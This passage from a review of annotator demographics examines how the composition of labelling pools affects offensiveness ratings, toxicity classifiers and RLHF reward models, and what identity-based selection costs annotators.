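The reading scores need a different interpretation from the ratings, because someone who marks the wrong words in a passage has made a mistake, whereas an older person who finds a comment more offensive has a different judgement. Pei and Jurgens connect the racial gaps in reading to unequal schooling and economic opportunity. They also checked 50 imperfectly scored questions by hand and found eight where the official answer was wrong and the annotators had the right one.

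Their significance tests are probably too generous. Each person rated 50 comments or emails, but the statistical model treats a person's ratings as if they came from 50 different people. A strict annotator is strict 50 times, so the data contain less independent evidence about groups than they seem to. If *m* is the number of ratings per person and ρ is the share of the remaining variation that comes from stable differences in strictness, the true uncertainty is larger by a factor of:

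√(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.2, which is about half the individual share in D3CODE, the factor is 3.3. The gap of 0.18 in offensiveness ratings between Black and Asian annotators would then have a standard error of about 0.15 instead of 0.045, so it could easily be due to chance. The age gap of 0.31 would be borderline significant.

Pei and Jurgens also compared their annotators' ratings with the scores that earlier annotators had given the same Reddit comments. White annotators' averages had a correlation of 0.66 with the earlier scores, while for Black and Asian annotators it was about 0.4. They conclude that the earlier scores probably reflect white people's views. There is a simpler explanation, because averaging several ratings removes noise. In a pool that mirrors the United States, most of a comment's 8.7 ratings come from white people and perhaps one from a Black person. When two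 single ratings agree at a level *r*, the reliability of an average of *n* ratings is:

reliability = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The reported agreement of 0.29 gives a reliability of 0.78 for the average of all 8.7 ratings, and that average correlated at 0.67 with the earlier scores. A single rating from a randomly chosen person should then correlate with those scores at about 0.41 (0.67 × √(0.29 / 0.78)). The number of ratings alone could therefore produce nearly the whole racial gap.

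According to Xu and Jurgens, *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender across NLP Tasks* (Biester, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) found that demographics did not consistently explain differences in labels for word similarity, sentiment, or whether one sentence follows from another. Xu and Jurgens also cite studies that did find differences between men and women in labels for hate speech and even grammar. Demographic differences appear more often in socially charged tasks than in judgements of word similarity, but the subject of a task doesn't reliably predict which traits will matter.

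An average difference of zero can also hide disagreement. Suppose men rate one comment a point higher than women do, and women rate another a point higher than men do. Their averages across the two comments are equal, although they disagree about both. The POPQUORN result for gender shows that neither men nor women were stricter overall, but not that they found the same comments offensive.

### Personality, politics and moral values

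Traits such as age and race might predict labels poorly because they are only indirectly related to how someone judges a comment. In *P1SCO*, Cercas Curry, De Francisci Morales and Aiello (2026) therefore also recorded annotators' personality and politics. They recruited 543 people in the United Kingdom and the United States to label 6,000 comments from Instagram, YouTube and Reddit. Annotators marked which of ten social meanings each comment expressed, such as support, conflict or knowledge sharing. They also answered ten questions measuring the "Big Five" personality traits, which include openness and conscientiousness.

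Annotators' personality was only weakly associated with their labels. More open people were slightly more likely to see an exchange of knowledge, and more conscientious people to see support. Demographic effects were modest, and clearest for gender, age and education. Political affiliation, which the researchers reduced to left, right or centre, did not stand out. The platform a comment came from affected the labels more than anything about the annotator, because people write different things on Instagram and Reddit.

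Men chose an average of 1.83 meanings per comment and women 1.70, and the meanings they chose differed somewhat. People of the same gender did not reliably agree more than the group as a whole. On whether Reddit comments conveyed knowledge, agreement (kappa) was 0.32 among women, 0.25 among men and 0.29 overall. Cercas Curry and colleagues conclude that demographics and personality shape labels systematically, but effects this small would give a builder little help in choosing annotators. Their tests comparing men and women also treat each person's 50 or so labels as independent, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

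Attitudes directly related to the task, such as the racist beliefs that Sap and colleagues measured, predict labels better. Moral values seem to lie in between. In the D3CODE study, Davani and colleagues asked annotators how much they valued things like caring for others and "purity" (avoiding physical or spiritual contamination). Annotators who scored one point above their country's average for care on a five-point scale rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. The difference for purity was 0.05 points.

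These two values statistically accounted for part of the difference between regions. A country's average level of care had no significant effect on ratings, although the estimate was larger than the individual one (0.27). The study covered only 21 countries, too few to measure this effect precisely. Even after accounting for moral values, most of the variation between individuals remains unexplained.

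### A baseline, a shift and a remainder

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, offer an explanation of why some researchers find demographics useful and others don't. They divide each person's judgement of a post into three parts:

judgement = baseline + demographic shift + individual remainder

The judgement is 1 if the annotator calls the post offensive and 0 if not. The baseline is the share of a broad pool of people who would call it offensive. The shift is how far people with the annotator's traits depart from the baseline on this post. The remainder is everything else, including personal experience, taste and carelessness, and averages zero.

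Suppose 40% of all annotators and 50% of those over 60 call a post offensive. If "offensive" counts as 1 and "not offensive" as 0, the label from an annotator over 60 is the overall average of 0.4, plus a shift of 0.1 for their age group, plus an individual remainder. The remainder is 0.5 if they find the post offensive and −0.5 if they don't. Either way, it is five times the size of the shift, so knowing an annotator's age hardly helps to predict their label.

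Wang and colleagues measured how much labels shift with annotators' demographics in three datasets, DICES, POPQUORN and D3CODE. No single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation between people judging the same item in D3CODE, 2.6% in POPQUORN or 1.7% in DICES. People agreed 63% to 71% of the time overall, and two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups.

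### How a small share of the variance can reverse a label

Percentages like these can make group differences sound negligible. Suppose two groups of equal size judge a post, and 30% of one group and 50% of the other call it offensive. The overall share is 40%, so the variance of a yes-or-no judgement is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Each group is 10 points from the overall share, so the variance between groups is 0.1² = 0.01. Group membership therefore explains:

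0.01 / 0.24 = 4.2% of the variance

A 20-point gap between groups, which would be large in an opinion poll, explains little of the variance in labels because people within each group disagree so much.

A trait can explain more of the variance in annotators' judgements yet reverse fewer labels, because the effect of a gap between two groups depends on where their shares lie. If 40% of one group and 60% of the other find a post offensive, group membership explains 4% of the variance, and a large pool from the first group would label the post inoffensive while one from the second would label it offensive. With only five annotators, the chance of an "offensive" majority would be 32% in the first group and 68% in the second. If the shares are 5% and 25%, group membership explains almost 8% of the variance, but both groups have a clear majority for "inoffensive".

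Small differences in agreement can be translated in the same way. For two groups of equal size in which shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ call a post offensive:

agreement within groups − agreement between groups = (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

By this formula, the largest difference Wang and colleagues found, 3.1 points, corresponds to a typical gap of about 18 percentage points between groups. A gap that size matters for disputed posts but usually not for others.

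### Why averages reveal what individual predictions hide

The individual remainder shrinks when a researcher averages many people's judgements, while the demographic shift does not. If σ² is the variance of one person's remainder and a model predicts the average judgement of *n* people, then:

expected squared error = the model's own error + σ²/*n*

If half the members of a group call a post offensive, the unavoidable error in predicting one member's label, σ², is 0.25. A reduction of 0.01 in the model's own error is hard to notice beside that. For the average label of 25 people, the unavoidable error falls to 0.01, so the same reduction is as large as the remaining noise. Demographic information is no more accurate for a group than for an individual, but its contribution is easier to see.

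Wang and colleagues tested this with nine language models that they only prompted and four that they trained. One version of each model was given only the post. Another was also given the annotator's traits, and a third had to reason about how someone with those traits might read the post. The results below are averages for the prompted models.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy for individuals | Squared error for groups | Squared error for the whole pool |
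|---|---|---|---|
| Post only | 58.7% | 0.263 | 0.191 |
| Post and traits | 58.9% | 0.230 | 0.132 |
| Post, traits and reasoning about them | 58.8% | 0.235 | 0.128 |

Including annotators' traits made almost no difference to predictions about individuals, but it clearly reduced the error in estimating what share of a group, or of the whole pool, found a post offensive. In the trained models, including traits slightly lowered accuracy for individuals but again improved the estimates for groups and the whole pool.

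Some of this improvement probably has little to do with capturing how groups differ. A model that sees only the post and always gives its most likely answer will predict the same "yes" or "no" for every annotator. It therefore estimates that either 100% or 0% of them would say "yes", which is badly wrong for any disputed post. Giving the model different annotator profiles makes its answers vary, and even arbitrary variation could bring the average closer to the true share.

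Wang and colleagues also asked the models directly what share of a broad pool would be offended, which avoids this problem. Models that saw only the post predicted that fewer than 10% of people would be offended for 37% of the posts, but this was true for only 17% of them. When the models also saw an annotator's traits, they made this prediction for about 26% of the posts, so part of the benefit came from prompting them to expect disagreement. The traits reduced the average squared error of the separate estimates only from 0.067 to about 0.06.

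Some evidence also suggested that models had learned about particular groups. The versions that reasoned about traits did better than chance at predicting which groups were stricter overall. The prompted models beat chance by less than four percentage points at predicting when a group would depart from its usual tendency on a particular post. In one successful case, a model expected a Japanese annotator to take offence at a post because of the history it touched on, although Japanese annotators were generally lenient. In other cases the reasoning relied on stereotypes, such as the idea that women are more sensitive.

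Knowing an annotator's demographics barely helps predict how that person will label a post, as in the experiments by Orlikowski and colleagues. With enough annotators, though, demographics could help a builder estimate how a label would change if half the pool were over 60.

### How many annotators a comparison needs

The number of annotators needed depends on whether the builder wants to compare groups on one item or across a whole dataset. For the post that 30% of one group and 50% of the other call offensive, the standard error of the measured gap, with *n* people from each group, is:

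√(0.3 × 0.7/*n* + 0.5 × 0.5/*n*)

| People from each group | Standard error of the 20-point gap |
|---|---|
| 3 | 39 points |
| 10 | 21 points |
| 25 | 14 points |
| 50 | 10 points |
| 100 | 7 points |

For many comments, D3CODE has three people per group, which is too few to usefully estimate the gap between groups on a single comment. Even with the 21 to 25 people in each of DICES-350's four main racial groups, a researcher could easily miss a gap of 20 points in one conversation. An 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level would require about 90 people from each group. Measuring an average gap over thousands of items takes far fewer labels per item, provided that many different people from each group take part.

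### Attributing polarised labels to groups

Averages can miss a group that is sharply at odds with everyone else on a few comments. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, therefore look for polarised labels, meaning ratings that form separate clusters, and try to find out which groups the clusters belong to. To measure polarisation, they draw a bar chart of the ratings for a comment and start at the tallest bar. If opinion has a single centre, the bars only get shorter on either side. The measure is:

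polarisation = largest rise between neighbouring bars, moving away from the tallest / height of the tallest bar

Suppose five men and five women rate a comment from 1 to 5. Four men give it 1 and one gives it 2, while one woman gives it 4 and four give it 5. A histogram of all ten ratings has bars of height 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4. The largest rise between neighbouring bars is 3, and the tallest bar is 4, so polarisation is 3/4. The men's ratings alone have a polarisation of 0, and so do the women's, so gender accounts for all of the polarisation.

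Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos tried every group of at least three annotators for comments from the Kumar and Sap datasets, which usually have five or six ratings each. For some comments, every group was still polarised, so no trait, recorded or not, could have explained the disagreement. For example, with ratings of 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, any three leave a gap in the middle of the chart. In DICES, the researchers could always find a group without polarisation.

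They suggest that small pools are missing a group that would have explained the split. But much of the difference between the datasets follows from arithmetic. Among any 11 people using a five-point scale, at least three must give the same rating, and those three form a group with no polarisation. So on this definition, disagreement that no grouping explains can exist only when there are few ratings. Finding three people who agree doesn't tell a builder why they agree.

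Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos therefore use a stricter test for real traits. They compare the polarisation within a group, such as women, with the average polarisation within randomly chosen groups of the same size:

score = (polarisation within the group − average within random groups) / (1 − average within random groups)

They calculate polarisation separately for each comment before averaging, because two comments can split the same groups in opposite directions. In their tests, estimates became more reliable with more annotators per comment, but improved little beyond 20. Twenty annotators per comment are enough to detect a pattern across a whole dataset. The method does not identify which individual comments a group reads differently. To find those, a builder would need annotator numbers closer to those in the table above.

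Race had a statistically significant association with polarisation in three of the four datasets. Women and men had significant scores in two datasets, but in DICES-990 these were tiny (−0.025 and 0.028). The highest score, 0.53, was for transgender people in the Kumar data, but it rests on very few ratings. Polarisation also changed steadily with how important religion was to annotators and how serious a problem they considered toxicity.

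The sign of these scores is hard to interpret. Under the formula, a positive score means that a group is more internally divided than a random group. But Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos take a positive score to mean that the group disagrees with everyone else, and a negative one to mean that it is internally divided. The sign also differed between datasets for Black annotators, whose score was −0.04 in DICES-350 and 0.09 in DICES-990. The results are therefore better evidence that race is associated with polarisation than of how any group judges.

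### Confounding and intersecting traits

Even a reliable difference between groups may have a cause other than the trait that defines them. In the D3CODE study, annotators in China gave unusually low ratings, averaging under 0.6. More than two thirds of them were between 30 and 50, an age band that made up less than half of the annotators in every other country. The low ratings could reflect Chinese norms, the annotators' ages, or something about the company's panel there. Davani and colleagues still found regional differences when they excluded China, and when they controlled for age, gender and social status one at a time. A combination of traits could still explain part of the gap.

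The study accepted only people who said they read and wrote English well. In Egypt or Vietnam, such people are likely to be better educated than most people there and more familiar with foreign media. If so, the study may understate how much national populations differ. Davani and colleagues also let annotators say that they did not understand a comment, and removed those answers. People in North America, Western Europe and Oceania gave this answer about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the region that includes China. It seems unlikely that native speakers understood less, but they may have been more willing to admit confusion. In that case, some ratings from other regions are guesses.

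Studying one trait at a time can also hide differences that depend on a combination of traits. Suppose a post is called offensive by 30% of young men, 30% of older women, 50% of older men and 50% of young women. If the four groups are the same size, the figure is 40% for men, women, young people and older people. A researcher who checked gender and age separately would find no effect of either, although some groups differ by 20 points.

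Finding such patterns takes many more annotators, because each extra trait multiplies the number of groups. Aroyo and colleagues planned DICES-350 around 12 combinations of age and race, with about ten people in each. Splitting those groups by two genders would leave about five people in each, and splitting them again by three levels of education would leave fewer than two. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their data were too sparse to estimate the effects of combined traits reliably. Their limit of 6.2% therefore applies to one trait at a time, and combinations of traits could explain more.

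## Does a different set of annotators produce a different model?

A gap between two groups' labels affects the people who use a system only if the gap survives aggregation and training. To test whether it does, a researcher can train the same model on labels from different annotator pools, keep everything else constant and compare the results. Few researchers have done this, and most of them used small models.

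### From labels to a classifier's decision

Suppose two pools label the same comments for a toxicity filter. The filter's decisions depend on four steps:

1. **Labels.** On a certain comment, 30% of one pool and 45% of the other choose "toxic".
2. **Aggregation.** With enough annotators, a majority vote labels the comment non-toxic for both pools, and the gap disappears. Averaging keeps it, as 0.30 and 0.45.
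3. **Training.** The model learns patterns that recur across many comments. It will mostly ignore a disagreement about one unusual comment, but it can learn a consistent disagreement about a reclaimed slur and apply it to new comments.
4. **Decision threshold.** The platform acts only on scores above a cutoff. Scores of 0.30 and 0.45 lead to the same decision at a cutoff of 0.5 and to different decisions at 0.4.

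### Three pools and three toxicity classifiers

Goyal and colleagues tested this in 2022 by training three copies of BERT, then a widely used language model, each on labels from one pool of annotators (African American, LGBTQ or "neither"). The pools had rated the same comments equally often, so the copies differed only in whose labels they learned from.

The odds of a toxic rating were only about 4% lower in the "neither" pool than in the LGBTQ pool, and not significantly different from those in the African American pool. Disagreement was concentrated in comments that mention an identity group, which made up 71% of the comments on which a specialised pool and the "neither" pool differed by a point or more, but only about half of those on which their averages matched.

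The trained models nevertheless gave some new comments very different scores. These are among the comments on which they differed most:

| Comment | Model from the "neither" pool | Model from the specialised pool |
|---|---|---|
| Objects to the idea that gay marriage is a sin | 0.520 | 0.115 (LGBTQ) |
| Mocks the growing number of letters in "LGBTQ" | 0.337 | 0.656 (LGBTQ) |
| Mocks the assumption that all Black people are the same | 0.561 | 0.247 (African American) |
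| Compares homicide figures for Black and white people | 0.178 | 0.393 (African American) |

At a cutoff of 0.5, the choice of pool reverses the decision on the first three comments. It doesn't change the decision on the fourth, although one score is more than twice the other. These are extreme cases, so we can't tell from them how often the filters would disagree in ordinary use.

Goyal and colleagues also measured how well each model separated toxic from non-toxic comments. They used AUC, the chance that a model scores a random toxic comment higher than a random non-toxic one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

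| Test set | "Neither" pool | LGBTQ pool | African American pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial sentences | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.972 |
| HateCheck, a set of hate speech test cases | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.709 |
| Civil Comments | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.914 |

The LGBTQ pool's model was the best of the three on HateCheck and the worst on Civil Comments. Ordinary crowdworkers labelled the Civil Comments test data, so a model that learned a different standard would score lower there even if that standard were better. The African American pool's model had the opposite results, which counts against a general rule that specialised pools produce better filters.

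The models also differed in how they treated harmless comments containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim", which toxicity filters often mistake for signs of abuse. Compared with the "neither" pool's model, the LGBTQ pool's model made this mistake less often with "queer", "homosexual" and "Muslim", and slightly less often with "gay". The African American pool's model did better on "Muslim" but worse on "gay" and "queer". So labels from one group often targeted by abuse don't necessarily reduce mistakes on harmless comments that mention another.

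Goyal and colleagues trained one model per pool, so chance variation between training runs could explain some of these gaps. Training on two random halves of a single pool would have shown how much two models can differ when their annotators come from the same group.

### African American English in older hate speech classifiers

The best-known evidence that classifiers absorb annotators' mistakes comes from *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019). Sap, Card and colleagues examined two collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. They used software to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in African American English. This likelihood had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and 0.36 with "abusive" in the larger one.

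They then trained a classifier on each collection. The table shows how often the classifiers wrongly applied these labels.

| Classifier and label | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller collection, "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Larger collection, "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The second classifier also made the opposite error. It classed 30.5% of the white-aligned tweets that annotators had marked as spam, abusive or hateful as ordinary, compared with 4.2% of those in African American English. On a separate set of tweets from people who had reported their race, the first classifier was 1.5 times as likely to label a tweet offensive if its author was African American rather than white. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison assumes the two groups' tweets are equally offensive on average.

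The annotators cannot be the whole cause. The 46.3% refers to tweets that the crowdworkers had not labelled offensive, so the classifier applied that label more readily than they did. How the builders collected the data probably contributed. They found the tweets in the smaller collection by searching for terms from a hate speech database, and annotators labelled only 17% of them harmless. The training data therefore contained few harmless tweets in African American English.

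*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) argues that a model trained on perfect labels can still learn a false association between dialect and abuse. Instead of changing the annotators, it proposes changing the training to discourage the classifier from using signs of dialect.

Sap and colleagues tested a change in the labelling task rather than in the pool of annotators. They had new crowdworkers rate 1,351 tweets and told some of them each tweet's likely dialect or its author's likely race. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating of whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone fell from 0.55 to 0.44 with either kind of information. About 75% of these crowdworkers were white, so a largely white pool gave noticeably different labels when it had more context. The researchers did not train a classifier on the new labels, so it is unclear how much of the improvement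 would have carried over to a model.

Using expert annotators did not remove the problem either. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets, and all five classifiers flagged African American English more often than Standard American English. According to Goyal and colleagues, the classifier trained on expert labels called tweets in African American English sexist at nearly twice the rate of white-aligned tweets.

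These error rates don't apply to current systems, because developers have long since replaced the methods used in Sap and colleagues' classifiers. Researchers still rely on the findings, however. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, a review from October 2026, cites both 2019 studies as evidence that automated moderation penalises dialect.

### How a reward model averages its annotators

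For a chatbot, the path runs from preference data to a reward model and then to the chatbot's behaviour. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, show what happens when groups with different preferences supply the data for one reward model. The best-fitting model reproduces the groups' average preference, with each group weighted by its share of the data:

P = Σ_g (share of group *g*) × (rate at which group *g* prefers A)

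R(A) − R(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

Suppose one group prefers answer A to answer B 60% of the time, and another group prefers it only 10% of the time. If the first group supplies 80% of the comparisons, the pooled preference for A is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. The reward model scores the answers equally, although neither group is evenly divided. If the groups instead supply equal shares, the pooled preference for A falls to 35% and B scores higher, even if neither group's preferences change.

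The next stage of training can enlarge this difference. Developers usually add a penalty for moving the chatbot too far from its starting behaviour. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of this tuning is:

odds of giving A rather than B = starting odds × e^((R(A) − R(B)) / β)

With a β of 1 and even starting odds, the chatbot would give A exactly as often as the pool prefers it. A lower β weakens the penalty and exaggerates the pool's preference. The last column of the table uses a β of 0.1.

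| First group's share | Pool's preference for A | R(A) − R(B) | How often the tuned chatbot gives A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 0.41 | 98% |
| 90% | 55% | 0.20 | 88% |
| 80% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 70% | 45% | −0.20 | 12% |
| 50% | 35% | −0.62 | 0.2% |

Reducing the first group's share from 90% to 70% moves the pool's preference by only 10 percentage points, but the chatbot goes from usually giving A to rarely giving it. The effect would be less extreme in real training, which stops short of this ideal. The effect also depends on the pool being closely divided. If the two groups preferred A 90% and 70% of the time, most of the pool's preferences would favor A whatever the groups' shares.

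Chakraborty and colleagues prove that a single reward model must serve some groups badly, and that the mismatch is worse for groups that are small or have unusual preferences. In a demonstration with GPT-2, an early language model, the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones. The tuned model wrote very positive text but did not keep it short.

Their remedy keeps the same annotators but infers groups from the pattern of their choices, fits a separate reward model to each group, and tunes the chatbot to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. This can protect a minority only if the builder has recruited its members. But *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that recruiting them isn't enough, because a reward model may not properly reflect the preferences of a diverse or representative pool.

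### Preferences that matter more to some people

A choice between two answers records which one a person prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on everyone's choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but seriously harms those who need the money.

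Suppose 20% of the students who use a chatbot have low incomes, and that including information about a grant in an answer is worth 10 points to each of them and −1 point to everyone else. The average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, so the chatbot should include the information if the aim is to maximise the average benefit. But only 20% of students prefer the answer that includes it, so the reward model gives a higher score to the answer that leaves it out. Recruiting annotators in proportion to the population wouldn't help, because low-income students would have to supply more than half of the comparisons to reverse the result. A developer could instead ask people how much each answer matters to them, or train the chatbot to ask about a student's finances.

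Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there are more than two answers and annotators compare every pair equally often, standard training ranks each answer by its average chance of beating the others. This is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count, which can favour compromises.

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) describes three simulated groups of 20 annotators. One prefers answers of 20 to 35 words, another 60 to 90 words, and the third technical answers of 40 to 60 words. If the first two groups both rank the technical answer second, it beats each rival two thirds of the time and wins, though only a third of the annotators like it best. The researchers kept the language model fixed to isolate the effect of averaging. Their annotators were programs with assigned preferences, so the experiment doesn't test whether recruiting different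 people changes a chatbot.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also note that annotators may have an incentive to misreport their preferences. In the college example, a low-income student who usually prefers other information could choose the Pell Grant answer every time to offset the majority. A builder comparing two pools of annotators would then measure strategic answering as well as preferences.

### Chatbots trained on different groups' ratings

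Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested the effect of the annotator pool with real people. They recruited 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany, who each rated five answers to prompts related to gender. A model without safety training had written the answers, so some were offensive. Participants rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that an answer was toxic, emotionally aware or helpful, among other qualities.

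Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than white participants. Members of the same group still disagreed a good deal. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement.

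The researchers then trained seven small language models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on each group's ratings separately. Each comparison used equal numbers of ratings from the two groups. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model from pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers from 0 to 1.

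| Groups compared | What GPT-4o-mini scored | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings minus men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals' ratings minus conservatives' | Emotional awareness | 0.049 |
| White participants' ratings minus Black participants' | Emotional awareness | 0.046 |

All three differences were statistically significant, so the choice of annotators changed the models. But it didn't significantly change every trait measured. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings instead of men's had no significant effect on emotional awareness.

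It is less clear that the models trained on women's, liberals' or white participants' ratings were better. GPT-4o-mini scored every answer by its own standard of emotional awareness. If Black participants meant something different by the term, a model that learned their standard well could receive a lower score. Two human experts agreed with GPT-4o-mini about 85% of the time on 50 answers, but they may share its standard. A fairer test would have members of each group judge all the models.

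What counts as better also depends on the purpose of the annotation. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* describes an "extension" model, in which annotators should judge as the system's designers would, so a shift towards another group's standard is an error. On the "authority" model, representation in the annotator pool contributes directly to fairness, so the same shift could be the reason for recruiting that group.

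### Pool composition compared with other design choices

Ali and colleagues also varied the rating scale, the handling of disagreement and the training method. They used the same toxicity score throughout, so the effects can be compared.

| Design choice | Options compared | Difference in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | Women or men | 0.035 |
| Rating scale | Five points or two | 0.044 |
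| Handling of disagreement | All ratings or a majority vote | 0.084 |
| Training method | DPO or GRPO | 0.139 |

GRPO, the alternative to DPO, has the model write several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The comparison between the two methods used models trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness at once, and the size of the difference may be specific to this set-up.

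Comparing an all-female pool with an all-male one exaggerates the effect of a realistic change in recruitment, because few builders choose between the two. If the effect is proportional, raising the share of women from 50% to 60% would change the toxicity score by only 0.0035. The prompts were also about gender, where differences between men and women should be relatively large. By contrast, many builders do choose between majority voting and keeping every rating.

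The methods of handling disagreement need careful comparison because they left different amounts of training data. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 compared with an untrained model, and averaging the ratings for each answer reduced it by 0.229. The reduction was 0.158 with majority voting, 0.146 with a single annotator's rating, and 0.039 with only the answers on which everyone agreed. The last method discarded most of the data because annotators disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers.

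But averaging, like majority voting, left one label per answer, and it worked nearly as well as keeping all the ratings. The amount of data therefore cannot explain why majority voting did worse. Ties are a more likely reason. Each answer had about three ratings on a five-point scale, so ties were common, and the researchers broke them at random, which amounts to picking one person's rating.

The result for rating scales is also uncertain, because Ali and colleagues created the two-point scale by converting five-point ratings and dropping the neutral ones, which removed data, instead of asking annotators to use two points. Finer scales have a drawback too, since Xu and Jurgens report that such scales increase disagreement between annotators. Xu and Jurgens also report that ratings and pairwise choices capture related but distinct judgements, so a builder can change the data by changing the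 response format, even with the same annotators.

These results don't show that the choice of annotators is generally unimportant. Ali and colleagues compared demographic groups, and people chosen for their attitudes or experience might differ more. An average over many prompts can also hide large differences on a few, such as those between Goyal and colleagues' classifiers.

The design choices can also determine how much influence the annotators have. If a builder discards every answer on which people disagree, recruiting a more diverse pool mainly adds to the discarded data. Ali and colleagues varied one choice at a time, so they did not test whether diversity matters more when the builder keeps all the ratings.

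Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, propose a training method that preserves differences within a pool of annotators. They group labels by the reasons annotators gave, by an established list of human values, or by annotators' backgrounds. The model learns a separate adjustment for each group, and training pushes its average prediction for a group towards that group's actual labels. The model can then predict that one group would probably object to a text and another would not.

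### Preferences that a model has before annotation

A model may already favour some groups' opinions before any annotator sees its answers. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compares the opinions that existing reward models favour with those of different demographic groups. The models consistently matched some groups' opinions more closely than others. Overall, how closely a model matched people's opinions depended more on the reward model than on the group.

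*The Ghost Annotator* (2026) reports a similar pattern in content moderation. The models were consistently furthest from the judgements of one demographic group, although it was the largest in the annotator pool, with 169 members. Models from different organisations showed nearly the same gap, which suggests a common source earlier in their development, such as the text they first learned from. If so, adding more annotators from that group would not be enough to close the gap.

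Neither study changed the annotator pool and retrained the models, so the common source remains a hypothesis. But the finding about the largest group shows that a builder cannot infer a group's influence on a model from its share of the annotators.

### What nobody has measured in the largest commercial models

No developer appears to have published an experiment in which it trained one of the largest commercial models twice from the same starting point, changing only the annotators. The size of the effect in those models is therefore unknown, and it could be larger or smaller than in the smaller experiments. Strong optimisation could exaggerate a slight preference in the annotator pool, as in the example with a β of 0.1. But later training on written rules, automatically checked answers or other models' judgements could outweigh the annotators' influence.

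Without the developers' data, outsiders can't test whether different annotators would produce a different model. Even the preference datasets that researchers can obtain often lack the necessary information. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), these datasets typically contain the prompt, the answers and the choice, but they don't reliably identify annotators and usually omit what annotators had seen beforehand and any measure of their state at the time. Researchers therefore often can't group the choices by annotator, or tell a lasting difference between two people from the effects of a long shift.

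A developer could test the effect of changing annotators without retraining a whole model. It could ask two pools of annotators to choose between the same answers to the same prompts, collect equal numbers of choices from each, and run preference training several times on each pool's data. Comparing models trained on two random halves of one pool would show how much difference arises by chance. People from both pools, and from groups in neither, could then judge the chatbots without knowing which pool's data each was trained on. Repeating the comparison after the remaining stages of training would show how much of the difference reaches users.

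## What selection by identity costs annotators, and what the law allows

A developer who wants labels from a group that often faces abuse online has to ask its members to read that abuse. The developer may also ask them to explain the insults, recall painful experiences and record their race, religion or sexuality. Anyone who labels abusive material faces some of these burdens. Selecting people by identity adds to the burden because it concentrates the work on fewer people and involves collecting information that could harm them if it leaked.

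### Reading abuse aimed at one's own group

*ModelCitizens* (2025) describes a toxicity dataset built from about 40,000 ratings by 828 people. The posts concerned eight groups, including Muslims, Black people and women, and half the ratings came from members of the group in question. This gives affected people a large say, but it also gives them a large share of the reading:

posts per person = posts × ratings per post / number of annotators

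Suppose a builder wants five ratings for each of 3,000 posts attacking one group. A general pool of 500 people would read 30 posts each. If the builder uses only 25 members of the group, each would read 600 posts attacking people like themselves.

*Locating Risk* (2025) cites studies that found burnout, secondary trauma and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) among people who review disturbing content. It adds that human workers get more of this content as developers automate the routine tasks. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes Michael Geoffrey Asia, a worker in Kenya who spent eight hours a day labelling pornography frame by frame and then worked a second job posing as a sex chatbot. He developed insomnia and PTSD. Abuse about one's own group is probably worse to read, but these sources cover disturbing content in general and don't measure the difference.

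An annotator's identity can also make it harder to get help. *Queering the Audits* (2026) reports on a workshop whose participants examined a hypothetical annotation system. They pointed out that queer annotators in hostile countries cannot safely explain why the work distresses them. Where the law criminalises them, they also cannot safely organise or go to court.

Some people seek out this work. One American rater, a former victims' advocate, always signed up for sensitive tasks because of that experience and a sense of duty. A builder who excluded such people to protect them would be making their decision for them and would lose their knowledge.

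### Explaining as extra work

Annotators' explanations are valuable, as the Chicago project showed, but they take time and can be painful to give. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021), which concerns AI in education, warns of an "epistemic burden" on marginalised communities and asks researchers to pay for everything they request.

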